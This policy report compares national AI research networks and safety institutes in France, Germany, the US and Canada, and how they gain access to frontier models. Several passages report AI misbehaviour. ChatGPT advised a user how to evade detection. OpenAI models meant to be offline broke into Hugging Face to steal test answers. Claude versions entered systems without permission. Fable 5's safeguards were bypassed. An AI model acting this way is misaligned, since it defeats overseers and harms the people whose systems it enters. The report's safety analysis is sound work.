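France, Germany and the United States, much like Canada, built networks of university-based institutes to strengthen research and the economy, and later added a small government body to study the risks of advanced AI. Britain, by contrast, created new bodies to pay for safety research. The American case also shows that an election can disrupt a safety priority, because the president who took office in January 2025 rejected much of his predecessor's approach to AI.

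### Four French institutes become nine clusters

France announced its AI strategy in March 2018, a year after Canada. The national audit court, the Cour des comptes, estimates in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the state committed just under €1.3 billion to the first phase, nearly half of it for research. The best-known part was four interdisciplinary "3IA" institutes in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur, with a total of 150 research chairs. Inria, the national computing research institute, estimates that the institutes financed nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in four years.

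An international jury chose the institutes in April 2019, but they only started in 2021, and their funding was for four years. In 2023 the member of parliament Philippe Pradal, in *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, was already asking the research minister about the future of one of them. The government responded with a second competition, for "IA Clusters". By June 2025 the government had committed €360 million to nine clusters and paid out €61 million. All four original institutes won again, but on very different terms. The Côte d'Azur institute had 47 chairs, one fewer than the Paris institute, yet its cluster received €20 million and the Paris one €75 million.

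The competition evidently moved money between cities, but it is much harder to tell whether it led researchers to change subjects. Each of the nine clusters has specialities, such as aeronautics in Toulouse and energy in Grenoble. None lists AI safety, though one in Paris covers law and ethics and the one in Rennes covers cybersecurity. The state also required private co-funding of at least 20%. Toulouse just reached that figure, while the Côte d'Azur and Paris-Saclay clusters raised more than twice their public grants. The sponsors include Airbus, L'Oréal, and two companies that develop AI models, Meta and Huawei. The Cour des comptes reasonably takes the private money as a sign of real demand, but companies mostly pay for research they can use, and few of them need research into the faults of frontier models.

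The clearest attempt to change direction came in 2023, after ChatGPT, when the government moved money within the strategy to generative AI. The court counts this as a success. France had one company building such models at the start of that year, and about ten others soon emerged. But the grants probably contributed little, because the main call for projects committed its first money in June 2024 and a year later had paid out €9 million of its €58 million. Other public help came sooner. Companies could use the national supercomputer, and the official coordinating the strategy met many founders before they had set up a company. The state may well have influenced where those founders based their companies, but most of them probably already knew what they wanted to build.

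A €73 million research programme had the opposite problem. Officials began designing it in late 2021 and consulted scientists widely, but generative AI did not emerge as a priority. Almost two years then passed between the announcement and the first commitments. One of the programme's themes is trustworthy AI, which the court links to controlling "le risque d'emballement", roughly the risk of a runaway. The court doesn't explain the phrase, which may refer to the loss of control that worries alignment researchers or to something much more ordinary. The programme has recruited 150 doctoral students, and conferences have accepted nearly 90 of its papers. Counting the papers about trust and checking what their authors wrote about before would be a fairly quick test of whether the programme redirected research.

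The strategy's results on talent are mixed at best. Only about 12 of the 150 chairs (8%) were international, and the court found that recruitment from abroad fell short of the government's ambitions. Some of those involved blamed low salaries and a lack of help settling in. Another €40 million for chairs was still uncommitted in June 2025. The court also reports that France has more than 4,000 AI researchers, but that total can't show how many would have left without the strategy.

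### A blunter audit than Canada's

The court is more independent than the ministry that evaluated Canada's strategy. Its auditors investigated about 20 organisations, interviewed about 50 people, and gave the administrations a chance to reply before publishing. Its report was also much blunter. It found that officials had great difficulty working out what the first phase had cost and had gradually stopped tracking their own indicators. The state launched the second phase without evaluating the first, and the third without thoroughly evaluating either.

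Officials can't reconstruct the budget, so an outsider can't calculate safety's share of it to test whether safety was a priority. The figures for the second phase are better, but they mostly show how slowly the state paid out the money. By June 2025 it had paid out only about a third. It had also cut the clusters' funding by 20% and their duration by two years during the negotiations.

The court is less convincing on what the strategy achieved. Its April 2023 audit concluded that giving priority to research had kept France from falling behind, which is a claim about what would have happened without that priority. Its 2025 report supports its account of later progress largely with international rankings. In one of them, France rose from thirteenth to fifth between September 2024 and September 2025. Research capacity can hardly have changed that much in a year, so the ranking must reflect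 something else, perhaps new companies or a change in the data.

Since 2018 the national research agency has also funded 720 AI projects, worth €340 million, through open calls with no set topic. These projects could serve as a comparison group for the clusters and the €73 million programme. If papers from both groups shifted toward trustworthy AI at the same rate, the government's choice of themes probably made little difference.

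The court itself recommends fewer scattered calls for projects, long-term contracts with universities, and more state influence over the purpose of public AI research. According to minutes from the Assemblée nationale, it also told the finance committee that universities and national research bodies each set their own strategies, often without regard to a national one. The official research strategy meant to guide them had expired five years earlier, so a minister who wanted to make safety a national research priority would have had no current document to put it in.

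The audit has at least given parliament grounds to question the government. Antoine Valentin's written question to the AI minister, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, contrasts the court's findings with the government's description of France as a leading AI power.

### INESIA: a name before a budget

France opened its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. It has four members: the national cybersecurity agency, Inria, PEReN (a government team of data specialists), and the national metrology laboratory, LNE. LNE (2025) reports that it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems and has specialised in this work for over 15 years. INESIA has no legal identity of its own. The state's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's business directorate jointly run it.

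This is a cheap and quick way to start, and it gives foreign safety institutes a point of contact. But it is then very hard to judge how much the network adds to what its members would have done anyway. LNE would have kept testing AI systems without INESIA, and a test it ran in 2024 as a metrology laboratory might look just like one it ran in 2025 as a member.

The government budgeted €36 million, about 3.3% of the second phase's €1.1 billion, for evaluating models and making them secure, including the creation of INESIA. By 30 June 2025, with six months of the phase left, it had committed none of this money and hadn't chosen an agency to distribute it. INESIA's members could still use their own budgets, so some testing may have gone ahead. Even so, the Cour des comptes listed INESIA among the initiatives that the state still needed to put into practice.

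France therefore gave safety an official place at least five months before it gave it any new money. Its idea of safety also leans toward security and public trust. The court lists disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and help with making weapons as examples of how people can use AI harmfully, but the list does not include alignment.

### German centres with permanent money

Since July 2022, Germany has funded five university AI competence centres permanently, whereas France gives its institutes short grants. The German centres are in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen, Dresden–Leipzig and Dortmund–Bonn, and together they receive roughly €100 million a year from the federal government and their host states. A sixth centre, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, is much older and works closely with industry. In its 2023 audit, the French court complained that four years was too short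 for the 3IA institutes and cited their German equivalents as the better model. Germany's 2018 strategy also promised 100 additional AI professorships, and by late 2023 the federal research ministry counted about 150.

Permanent funding should suit slow research. If the American results on the Hughes investigators also hold in Germany, researchers who don't have to worry about renewal should explore more. But a government that funds an institute permanently can't threaten to withdraw the money, a threat that worked on the Alan Turing Institute. A German minister who wanted the Munich centre to take up alignment would have to offer it extra money or persuade its professors.

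The count of professorships has the same weakness as the count of Canada's chairs, since it can include people who were already in the country. Experts reviewed the centres before their funding became permanent, but a review of scientific quality doesn't measure what would have happened without the money. The commission of experts that advises the federal government on research has since warned that Germany lags well behind the United States and China in AI. That is weak evidence about the centres, because a centre could do excellent work in a country that is losing ground.

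Some of the centres describe their work as trustworthy AI, which, like France's trust theme, could cover anything from robust image recognition to the oversight of advanced systems. The published totals don't divide the research by subject, so it is unclear whether Germany passes the agenda test or the safety test.

### A German safety institute without a budget line

In May 2024 Germany signed an international statement in Seoul supporting the creation of safety institutes. Two years later, on 8 June 2026, its National Security Council approved a German AI Safety and Security Institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The issue had become prominent during a debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model against the German financial system, according to Wählisch (2026) in *What Germany's AI Security Institute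 Could Learn From Other Countries*.

Germany's digital and interior ministries set up the institute jointly, according to Invest in Berlin's *AISI Deutschland*. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, had suggested in *AI Security Institute* (2026) that it be attached to the digital ministry, with one ministry clearly in charge so that the institute could decide quickly. Like INESIA, the institute began with people the state already employed. The Federal Office for Information Security covers security, meaning mainly cyberattacks, and the Federal Network Agency covers safety. The initial staff were at work by early August and had begun talking to their French and British counterparts. On 31 August the government formally announced the institute, initially based in Berlin.

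Funding is the biggest gap. The cabinet adopted its draft 2027 budget in July, a month after the decision to create the institute. In *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), the association Bitkom complained that it was still unclear whether the draft included any money for the institute, or under which heading. Bitkom wants at least €75 million a year, while other proposals start at about €60 million.

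Parliament would almost certainly have to vote new money for an institute on the scale Bitkom wants, because a sum of that size would be difficult to find by trimming other programmes. The institute would cost nearly as much as the digital ministry's budget line for data infrastructure and AI, which is €81.2 million in the draft, down €7.8 million from 2026. It would cost more than twice the ministry's €35.2 million line for innovative uses of AI.

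Even with the money, the institute might not be able to hire. German law generally forbids federally funded bodies to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a state-owned company, like the federal agency for disruptive innovation, whose own statute lets it decide on exceptions to the pay rule. That agency can also carry over 30% of its annual federal allocation into later years, which would help an institute whose priorities can change within months. Parliament would have to write both freedoms into law, because the legal form alone doesn't grant them. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it couldn't yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure.

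The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. Outside groups want the institute to cover biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and loss of control over AI, as its British counterpart does. The government has promised a broader second phase, in which the institute would also assess the opportunities of advanced AI and share findings with companies and civil society. This phase could add work on alignment, but advising businesses could also take attention away from risks.

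Several regions have asked to host the institute. Saarland offered to cover its rent for a time, and Bavaria campaigned for Munich. The government hasn't said where the second phase will be, so regions may compete for it again. Regional politicians' interest in hosting the institute may help protect its budget, but it could also put the institute far from the ministries it is supposed to advise.

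So far the institute has little connection with the competence centres. Pralle and colleagues describe research that would support the institute's own testing and advice, but they mention no grants for university researchers. The institute could therefore hire a few people from the centres without changing what the other researchers work on. Canada's safety institute has a far smaller budget than the German proposals call for, but its grants give professors a reason to consider safety.

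### American institutes with themes set in advance

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most federally supported basic research in American computer science, started its National AI Research Institutes in 2020. Each is a group of universities that receives about US$20 million over five years, sometimes with a contribution from another federal agency. By 2023 there were 25. NSF chooses themes, such as farming, weather, education and cybersecurity, before anyone applies. This gives NSF more influence over what is studied than CIFAR has when it appoints a chair, though the professors still write the research plan.

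One theme in the 2023 round was trustworthy AI, and the award went to the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland. NIST, the federal standards agency, shared the cost. TRAILS researchers study how people affected by AI systems can take part in designing them, what makes people trust them, and how to govern them. This work addresses safety mostly in the sense of present harms.

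NSF also ran a smaller programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, that was closer to alignment research. It combined federal money with donations from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures. Applicants had to show how they would establish with high confidence that a system was safe, including when it received inputs unlike its training data. In October 2023 NSF announced US$10.9 million for the first 11 projects, or about US$1 million each.

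The demand for strong evidence of safety probably made relabelling harder, since a slightly more accurate image classifier wouldn't qualify. But researchers who already worked on proving things about software and robots had an obvious advantage, and many could apply without changing subject. As with OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, the donors' share might have reached safety research anyway. NSF's own contribution more likely added to the total, and NSF's reputation may have attracted computer scientists who would never have applied to a foundation worried about advanced AI.

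The United States has the best data for an agenda test, because NSF publishes the names of its grant holders and a summary of each project. Anyone could compare what the 11 teams wrote before 2023 with what they wrote afterwards, and do the same for similar scientists with ordinary NSF grants. NSF keeps the names of rejected applicants confidential, so only NSF could repeat the Swedish comparison of winners and losers. The published data on talent is much weaker, because a list of students trained doesn't show who would otherwise have joined a company or who joined one later.

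The table compares the three networks with Canada's. The sums cover different things, so they are only a rough guide to scale. The French figure, for example, includes computing and support for companies.

| Country | Main aim | Public money a year | Share for safety | Evidence of redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Attract researchers, spread the use of AI | About C$28 million for CIFAR's AI programme and the three institutes | None earmarked in that sum; the safety institute started with C$10 million a year | 65% of responding chairs reported an influence, direction unknown |
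| France | Build research centres, then spread AI through the economy | About €280 million for the whole strategy, 2023–25 | 3.3% programmed, none of it committed by June 2025 | Money moved to generative AI; effect on researchers unmeasured |
| Germany | Strengthen research through permanent centres and professorships | About €100 million for the five university centres | Unknown for the centres; the safety institute's budget was unsettled in August 2026 | None apparent |
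| United States | University research on themes NSF chooses | About US$100 million for the 25 institutes of 2023 | About 4% for TRAILS, plus the separate safety grants | Themes set in advance; no before-and-after study apparent |

### Safety after a change of president

President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The director of the federal AI Safety Institute left in February. In March, the institute's outside research partners received new instructions that dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center was now to focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and the risks of foreign AI systems. It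 was also to resist what the administration considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

The organisation continued after the election, but the government changed its name and much of its purpose within five months. Model testing for national security fared best, while work on bias lost its official backing and alignment lost most of its prominence. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 still called for research on interpreting, controlling and hardening AI systems, which overlaps considerably with alignment research. Britain's institute had changed its name a few months earlier with a similar shift toward security, but funding for alignment there increased.

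The university institutes were better protected. TRAILS had a five-year award due to run until 2028. In July 2025 NSF announced US$100 million for five institutes and a central hub, with support from the bank Capital One and the chipmaker Intel. One of the five, led by Brown University, is to develop AI assistants that people can trust in mental health care. Topics close to safety research on present harms could apparently still win funding when applicants presented them as useful technology.

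NSF can still cancel a grant after awarding it, however. In spring 2025 it cancelled more than 1,000, many of them on diversity or misinformation. Some of the Canadian safety programme's projects on disinformation and bias would have been at risk under the same rules. The White House also proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half for 2026, though Congress largely refused. Grants like those for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems are vulnerable in a less visible way, because a government that has lost interest can let the funding end by not announcing another competition.

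Other countries' safety bodies have fared better after changes of government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British institute, and Labour kept it after the 2024 election. Germany signed the Seoul statement under Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, and created its institute under a Christian Democratic chancellor. In both countries the new government saw advanced AI as a security problem, which may be why it kept its predecessor's commitment. Research on bias or on how AI affects society lacks that protection, and would need multi-year funding from more than one source to be reasonably safe from the next change of government.

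## How middle powers gain access to frontier models and test them

A safety institute can test only the models it can get access to. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so an institute in Ottawa or Tokyo usually needs the cooperation of a foreign company. In 2026 it also began to need the consent of that company's government. Canada tried twice that year to see more than the public could, once at OpenAI and once at Anthropic. Neither attempt seems to have given its safety institute an unreleased frontier model to test.

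### From an ordinary account to the company's files

Anyone can pay to send questions to a commercial model and find out, for example, whether it gives a fraudster usable advice in Farsi. But this reveals less than other kinds of access, because the tester sees only the finished product, after the public has started using it, and often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter.

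| Access | What a tester can learn | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | How the released product answers, with its safeguards on | Ordinary subscribers |
| Downloadable model | How the model works inside, and what it does once someone removes its safeguards | Anyone with enough computing |
| Restricted release | What a model withheld from the public can do in the user's own systems | Canada's cybersecurity centre, from June |
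| Pre-release testing | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, while the developer can still fix them | Britain's AI Security Institute, with an interruption |
| Internal safety records | How the company handles warnings, incidents and dangerous users | The Canadian AI Safety Institute's request to OpenAI |
| Work inside the company | How staff train models and decide what is safe enough | OpenAI's pilot for outside evaluators |

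Getting one kind of access doesn't guarantee the others. A pre-release tester may know a lot about a model's hacking skills but nothing about the staff who review suspicious accounts. Companies also have better reasons to refuse some requests, such as those for user records, which contain private conversations.

Companies can also overstate the access they give. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) reports that the pilot programme looks much more restrictive.

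### OpenAI's protocols and the missing report

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot eight people dead, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content but had not told the police. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), some of the company's safety staff had wanted to alert them. The attacker had also used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

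In a letter to AI minister Evan Solomon later that month, OpenAI promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to regularly reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence. Global News reported that OpenAI also acknowledged it would now report the first account to the police, under rules it had updated "several months ago". The most important change therefore seems to have come before the shooting, so Canadian pressure can't explain it.

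Pressure probably produced some of the other commitments. When Solomon met Altman in March, Altman agreed to set up a direct contact with the federal police and to check previously flagged cases against the new rules, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

Once the two had met, the government announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would look into OpenAI's model at Solomon's request and give his office advice. On 10 April he announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). Twenty days later he said the process wasn't finished. The institute was still working out what it would get, and the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms (iNFOnews, *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler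 Ridge before regulating*).

The report doesn't seem to have appeared. In July the Canadian AI Safety Institute listed nothing about OpenAI on its website. It may have advised the minister privately, as the government had first described. But Solomon had promised the public "accountability", which private advice does little to provide.

The public learned much more from Mother Jones. In September the magazine's Mark Follman, who had reviewed large parts of the attacker's chat history, reported that ChatGPT had explained why OpenAI flagged the first account and advised the attacker how to avoid being flagged again. Solomon's office said he had not known about these specific conversations (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*), so more than seven months after the shooting, a reporter knew more about the chats than the minister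 did. That doesn't prove OpenAI broke a promise, because a company's protocols are different from a user's chats.

OpenAI's safeguards had failed in two ways, and an outsider would need different access to discover each. Its software flagged the first account, but the people who reviewed it decided not to call the police. To discover that, an investigator would need the company's thresholds and its record of the decision, since testing a model wouldn't reveal it. The chatbot also gave advice on avoiding detection. A tester with an ordinary account can look for that kind of fault, and the Canadian institute didn't need OpenAI's permission to try, though it hasn't said whether it did.

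Public anger gave ministers some leverage over what OpenAI promised, because Solomon could call in its chief executive and threaten legislation. He had much less leverage over what the company disclosed, because the safety institute had no legal power to demand documents. He also weakened his position in April by saying the government had to see OpenAI's information before it could regulate. That gives a company that would rather avoid regulation a reason to delay, though there is no evidence that OpenAI stalled deliberately.

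CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that enforceable legal duties are needed because of the gap between OpenAI's commitments and their implementation. The government has moved somewhat toward such duties. In April it hadn't decided whether its planned online harms bill would cover chatbots, but by June the bill was expected to cover them. After the magazine's report, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant that bill or a separate one (Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

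British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the part AI played, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. The inquest may get further than the safety institute did because it can summon witnesses, although it may be harder to get evidence from a company based in California.

### Canada's route to Mythos

While the institute was negotiating with OpenAI that spring, Canada also had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. It offered the model to around 50 organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first.

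Osman and Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* that no Canadian department or company was on the list in mid-April. Solomon met Anthropic's executives and came away confident in Canada's defences, but wouldn't say whether he had asked for access. The Bank of Canada had already called in banks and regulators to discuss the threat.

By then, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and found that it could attack weakly protected systems on its own in a simulation. The institute couldn't determine whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, which is what worries banks most. Even a well-funded tester with early access may not be able to answer that question.

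Canada gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in early June, when the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries (Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026)). The access went through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's electronic intelligence agency, and the safety institute had no announced role. This made sense because the centre's job was to find weaknesses in government services and critical infrastructure before attackers did.

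But using a model to check your own software is different from testing the model. A cybersecurity team wants to know what flaws Mythos can find in a Canadian tax system, while a safety tester wants to know whether Mythos stays within its instructions, conceals what it is doing, or can be persuaded to attack a hospital. The centre could have passed useful observations to the safety institute, but there is no public evidence that the institute could use the access for its own experiments.

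Canada was still "reliant on the will of a US company", as BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* put it. Access also depended on the American government. Within two weeks, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

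Carney told reporters that Canada would be at fault if it failed to "build out and diversify" (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*), and he didn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Canadians could use Fable again by early July (Riehl, 2026, *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*). Mythos 5 came back only for American-based organisations that the US government had approved. It is unclear whether Canada's cybersecurity centre kept its access to the older preview model throughout.

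In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to the institute. The official explanation was partly that American systems should be secured first and partly that "they're American companies". Washington dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

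Britain's head start in April shows that technical capacity can help a country get early access to frontier models. A developer is more willing to share an unreleased model when the testers can tell it something it doesn't know. But even the well-staffed and well-funded British institute lost early access in September. Its testing was voluntary, so it had no right to demand access when Washington objected.

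Canada's own success in June is weaker evidence of leverage, because it joined alongside many other countries. Anthropic wanted important software repaired before other companies released comparable models, which it expected within six to 12 months. Canada benefited because its interests matched Anthropic's. Access was much harder to get in the OpenAI case, where interests conflicted because a full account of why nobody called the police could only embarrass the company.

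### The network and its joint tests

Governments with little access of their own can pool staff and methods. Canada belongs to an international network of safety institutes that governments announced in Seoul in May 2024. The other founding members are Australia, Britain, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, though the Canadian institute's website still used the old name in July 2026. The new name omits "safety", as do the new names of the American and British institutes, but it suits the network's joint exercises, which have mostly been about how to measure things.

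The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first exercise in November 2024. It was meant to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and compare their results, which is hard because small differences in wording or settings can change a model's score. The testers used Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had already released for download. They measured its general academic knowledge and its ability in several languages, and checked whether it invented details when asked to answer from a supplied text. None of these tests measured whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

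Singapore and Japan then led a test of whether safeguards hold up outside English. It worked roughly like this:

1. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards.
2. They put the prompts to two downloadable models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.
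3. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable.
4. People reviewed the answers as well, so that the institutes could see where the automated judge went wrong.

The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated judge both varied with the language and the type of harm. The judge's reliability matters a lot for anyone who wants to test at low cost. If an automated judge misclassifies answers in Telugu, an institute could run thousands of tests and report that a model is safe when it isn't.

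According to ISED, Canada contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual tests led by Singapore and Britain. All three languages have many speakers in Canada, so the choice served Canadians as well as the network.

The members' third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps instead of just answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Every founding member except the United States took part. They ran public tests on downloadable and closed models, and focused more on problems of method than on comparing the models. One problem is that an agent that doesn't leak a file may have detected the danger or may have failed partway through the task. A tester has to read the record of its steps to find out which.

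These exercises have produced useful methods, but they haven't solved the access problem. The first two used models that anyone could download, so members didn't need any company's permission. There is little public evidence that a developer changed a model because of the results.

Singapore has gained the most standing from the three exercises. Araujo and colleagues had doubted whether its Digital Trust Centre, based at Nanyang Technological University, was really a safety institute, but it helped lead all three, which is decent evidence that it is. Japan's institute, housed in a government agency for information technology, has put more of its effort into guidance, and in 2024 it published guides on how to evaluate AI systems and how to attack them to find their weaknesses. Neither country controls a leading developer, but both found a subject on which American and British testers needed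 help.

Canada's role has been more modest. It hosted the network's third in-person meeting, in Vancouver in July 2025, where members made decisions about priorities and governance. Canada and Australia also jointly lead the work on AI-generated content.

### Agreements with Cohere and Britain

Canada has a developer of its own in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models mainly for businesses and governments. By September 2025, Cohere had a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. ISED's briefing lists the memorandum among partnerships for safety research and testing, but doesn't mention which models the institute may examine, whether the institute can examine them before release, or who decides what it may publish.

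Those terms matter because the government also supports Cohere and has promised up to C$240 million for its computing. Suppose the institute's researchers found that one of Cohere's models leaked customers' data. A minister who had presented the company as a national success might prefer to let it fix the problem quietly. That could be a reasonable first step, but a public tester needs the right to publish its findings eventually.

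Working with Cohere would give the institute's staff practice dealing with a commercial developer, and they could learn what records to ask for. They wouldn't find out much about what the newest American models can do.

Britain is probably Canada's best partner for that. The two governments have worked together on AI safety since May 2024. ISED published the terms of a renewed partnership on 13 October 2026, two days after the Telegraph reported that the US government had changed its position on British testing. The countries will work on standards that each can recognise, share information about frontier risks, and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them.

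The most valuable part may be the promise to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. If British testers discover that an unreleased model can break into a common industrial control system, Canada's cybersecurity officials could hear about it in time to act, without using the model themselves. This would depend on what the developer allowed Britain to pass on, and companies that share unreleased models are likely to set conditions.

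The governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and their statement includes no budget or timetable. Staff exchanges would probably help Canada more than another agreement on principles. A Canadian who spent a year on the British testing team would come home knowing how to run the tests and deal with the companies.

### What a small institute can add

A small institute would waste effort by repeating some of the tests that larger institutes already run. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks requires rare specialists and sometimes secret knowledge. A Canadian team that repeated Britain's cyberattack tests with a fraction of the staff would mostly learn what Britain could have told it. And if ten institutes all ask for access to the same model in the weeks before its release, the developer will probably choose two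 or three and refuse the rest rather than support ten teams.

Language coverage is a better reason to have more institutes, since the joint tests found real differences between languages. Britain or the developers could hire Farsi speakers, but they are unlikely to cover every language. The ten languages in the joint test did not include Cree or Inuktitut, which few governments besides Canada's have much reason to check.

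Replication is useful when it is selective. If several governments rely on one British result, a mistake in the test affects all of them. A small institute could rerun a sample of the British tests on models that are already public, which costs much less than designing the tests. Its results would come too late to delay a release, but they could show which kinds of test to trust next time.

A country that relied entirely on Britain for early warnings could have lost them in September, when Washington intervened. Having its own institute wouldn't have prevented that, because Canada or Japan would have depended on the same American companies and the same White House. A separate institute can still offer its own reading of the evidence. British officials might have diplomatic reasons to play down a fault in an American model, and Canadian testers with access to the same results could disagree.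 But the Canadians would have diplomatic reasons of their own, because Canada's economy depends so closely on the United States.

The most sensible plan for a small institute is probably to test models that anyone can use or download, in languages and settings that larger institutes neglect, and to rely on Britain for early warnings. That plan would not have obtained OpenAI's records after Tumbler Ridge. A government is more likely to get records like those if the law requires companies that serve its citizens to hand them over, and a middle power can pass such a law without controlling a frontier developer.

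## Joint declarations and coalition proposals by middle powers

An AI company can ignore a law in one mid-sized country more easily than the same law in twenty. In the autumn of 2026, middle powers issued two joint declarations on frontier AI, one led by Finland and Norway and the other by France, but neither is legally binding. Some researchers and campaigners want middle powers to go further by building AI together or barring unsafe companies from their markets. Such plans need leverage over American and Chinese developers, and national AI institutes have very little.

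### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Both declarations followed a summer of security incidents involving AI companies' models. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, recounts them in an essay that Puel (2026) presents in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*. In July, OpenAI models that were supposed to be cut off from the internet got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise they had been set. Versions of Anthropic's Claude also entered a company's systems without permission during tests.

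On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a one-page appeal, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

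The leaders wanted companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify that countries and companies meet them, and call states together when AI passes agreed levels of ability.

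The leaders' demand for "mandatory" testing is weaker than it sounds. They addressed it to companies and didn't commit to passing laws themselves, so a company could satisfy it by making testing compulsory under its own rules. They also left the thresholds undefined. If a model became able to attack well-defended computer networks unaided, the proposed institution could call a meeting, but the leaders didn't propose giving it the power to stop anyone from releasing the model.

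### The Paris Call

France had not joined the September call, a fact Le Monde Informatique put in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France was preparing its own meeting. That month it also held the presidency of the UN Security Council, which it used to bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to the Council on 23 September. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, at a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

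This time companies signed too. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and no longer included Japan's Sakana AI, which made nine countries and nine companies. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version doesn't.

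| Subject | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with enough access for independent evaluators | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Signatories commit to sharing information, but only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements |
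| New institution | UN members explore creating one | Signatories explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
| Shutdown | Not covered | Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop their models, including during training |
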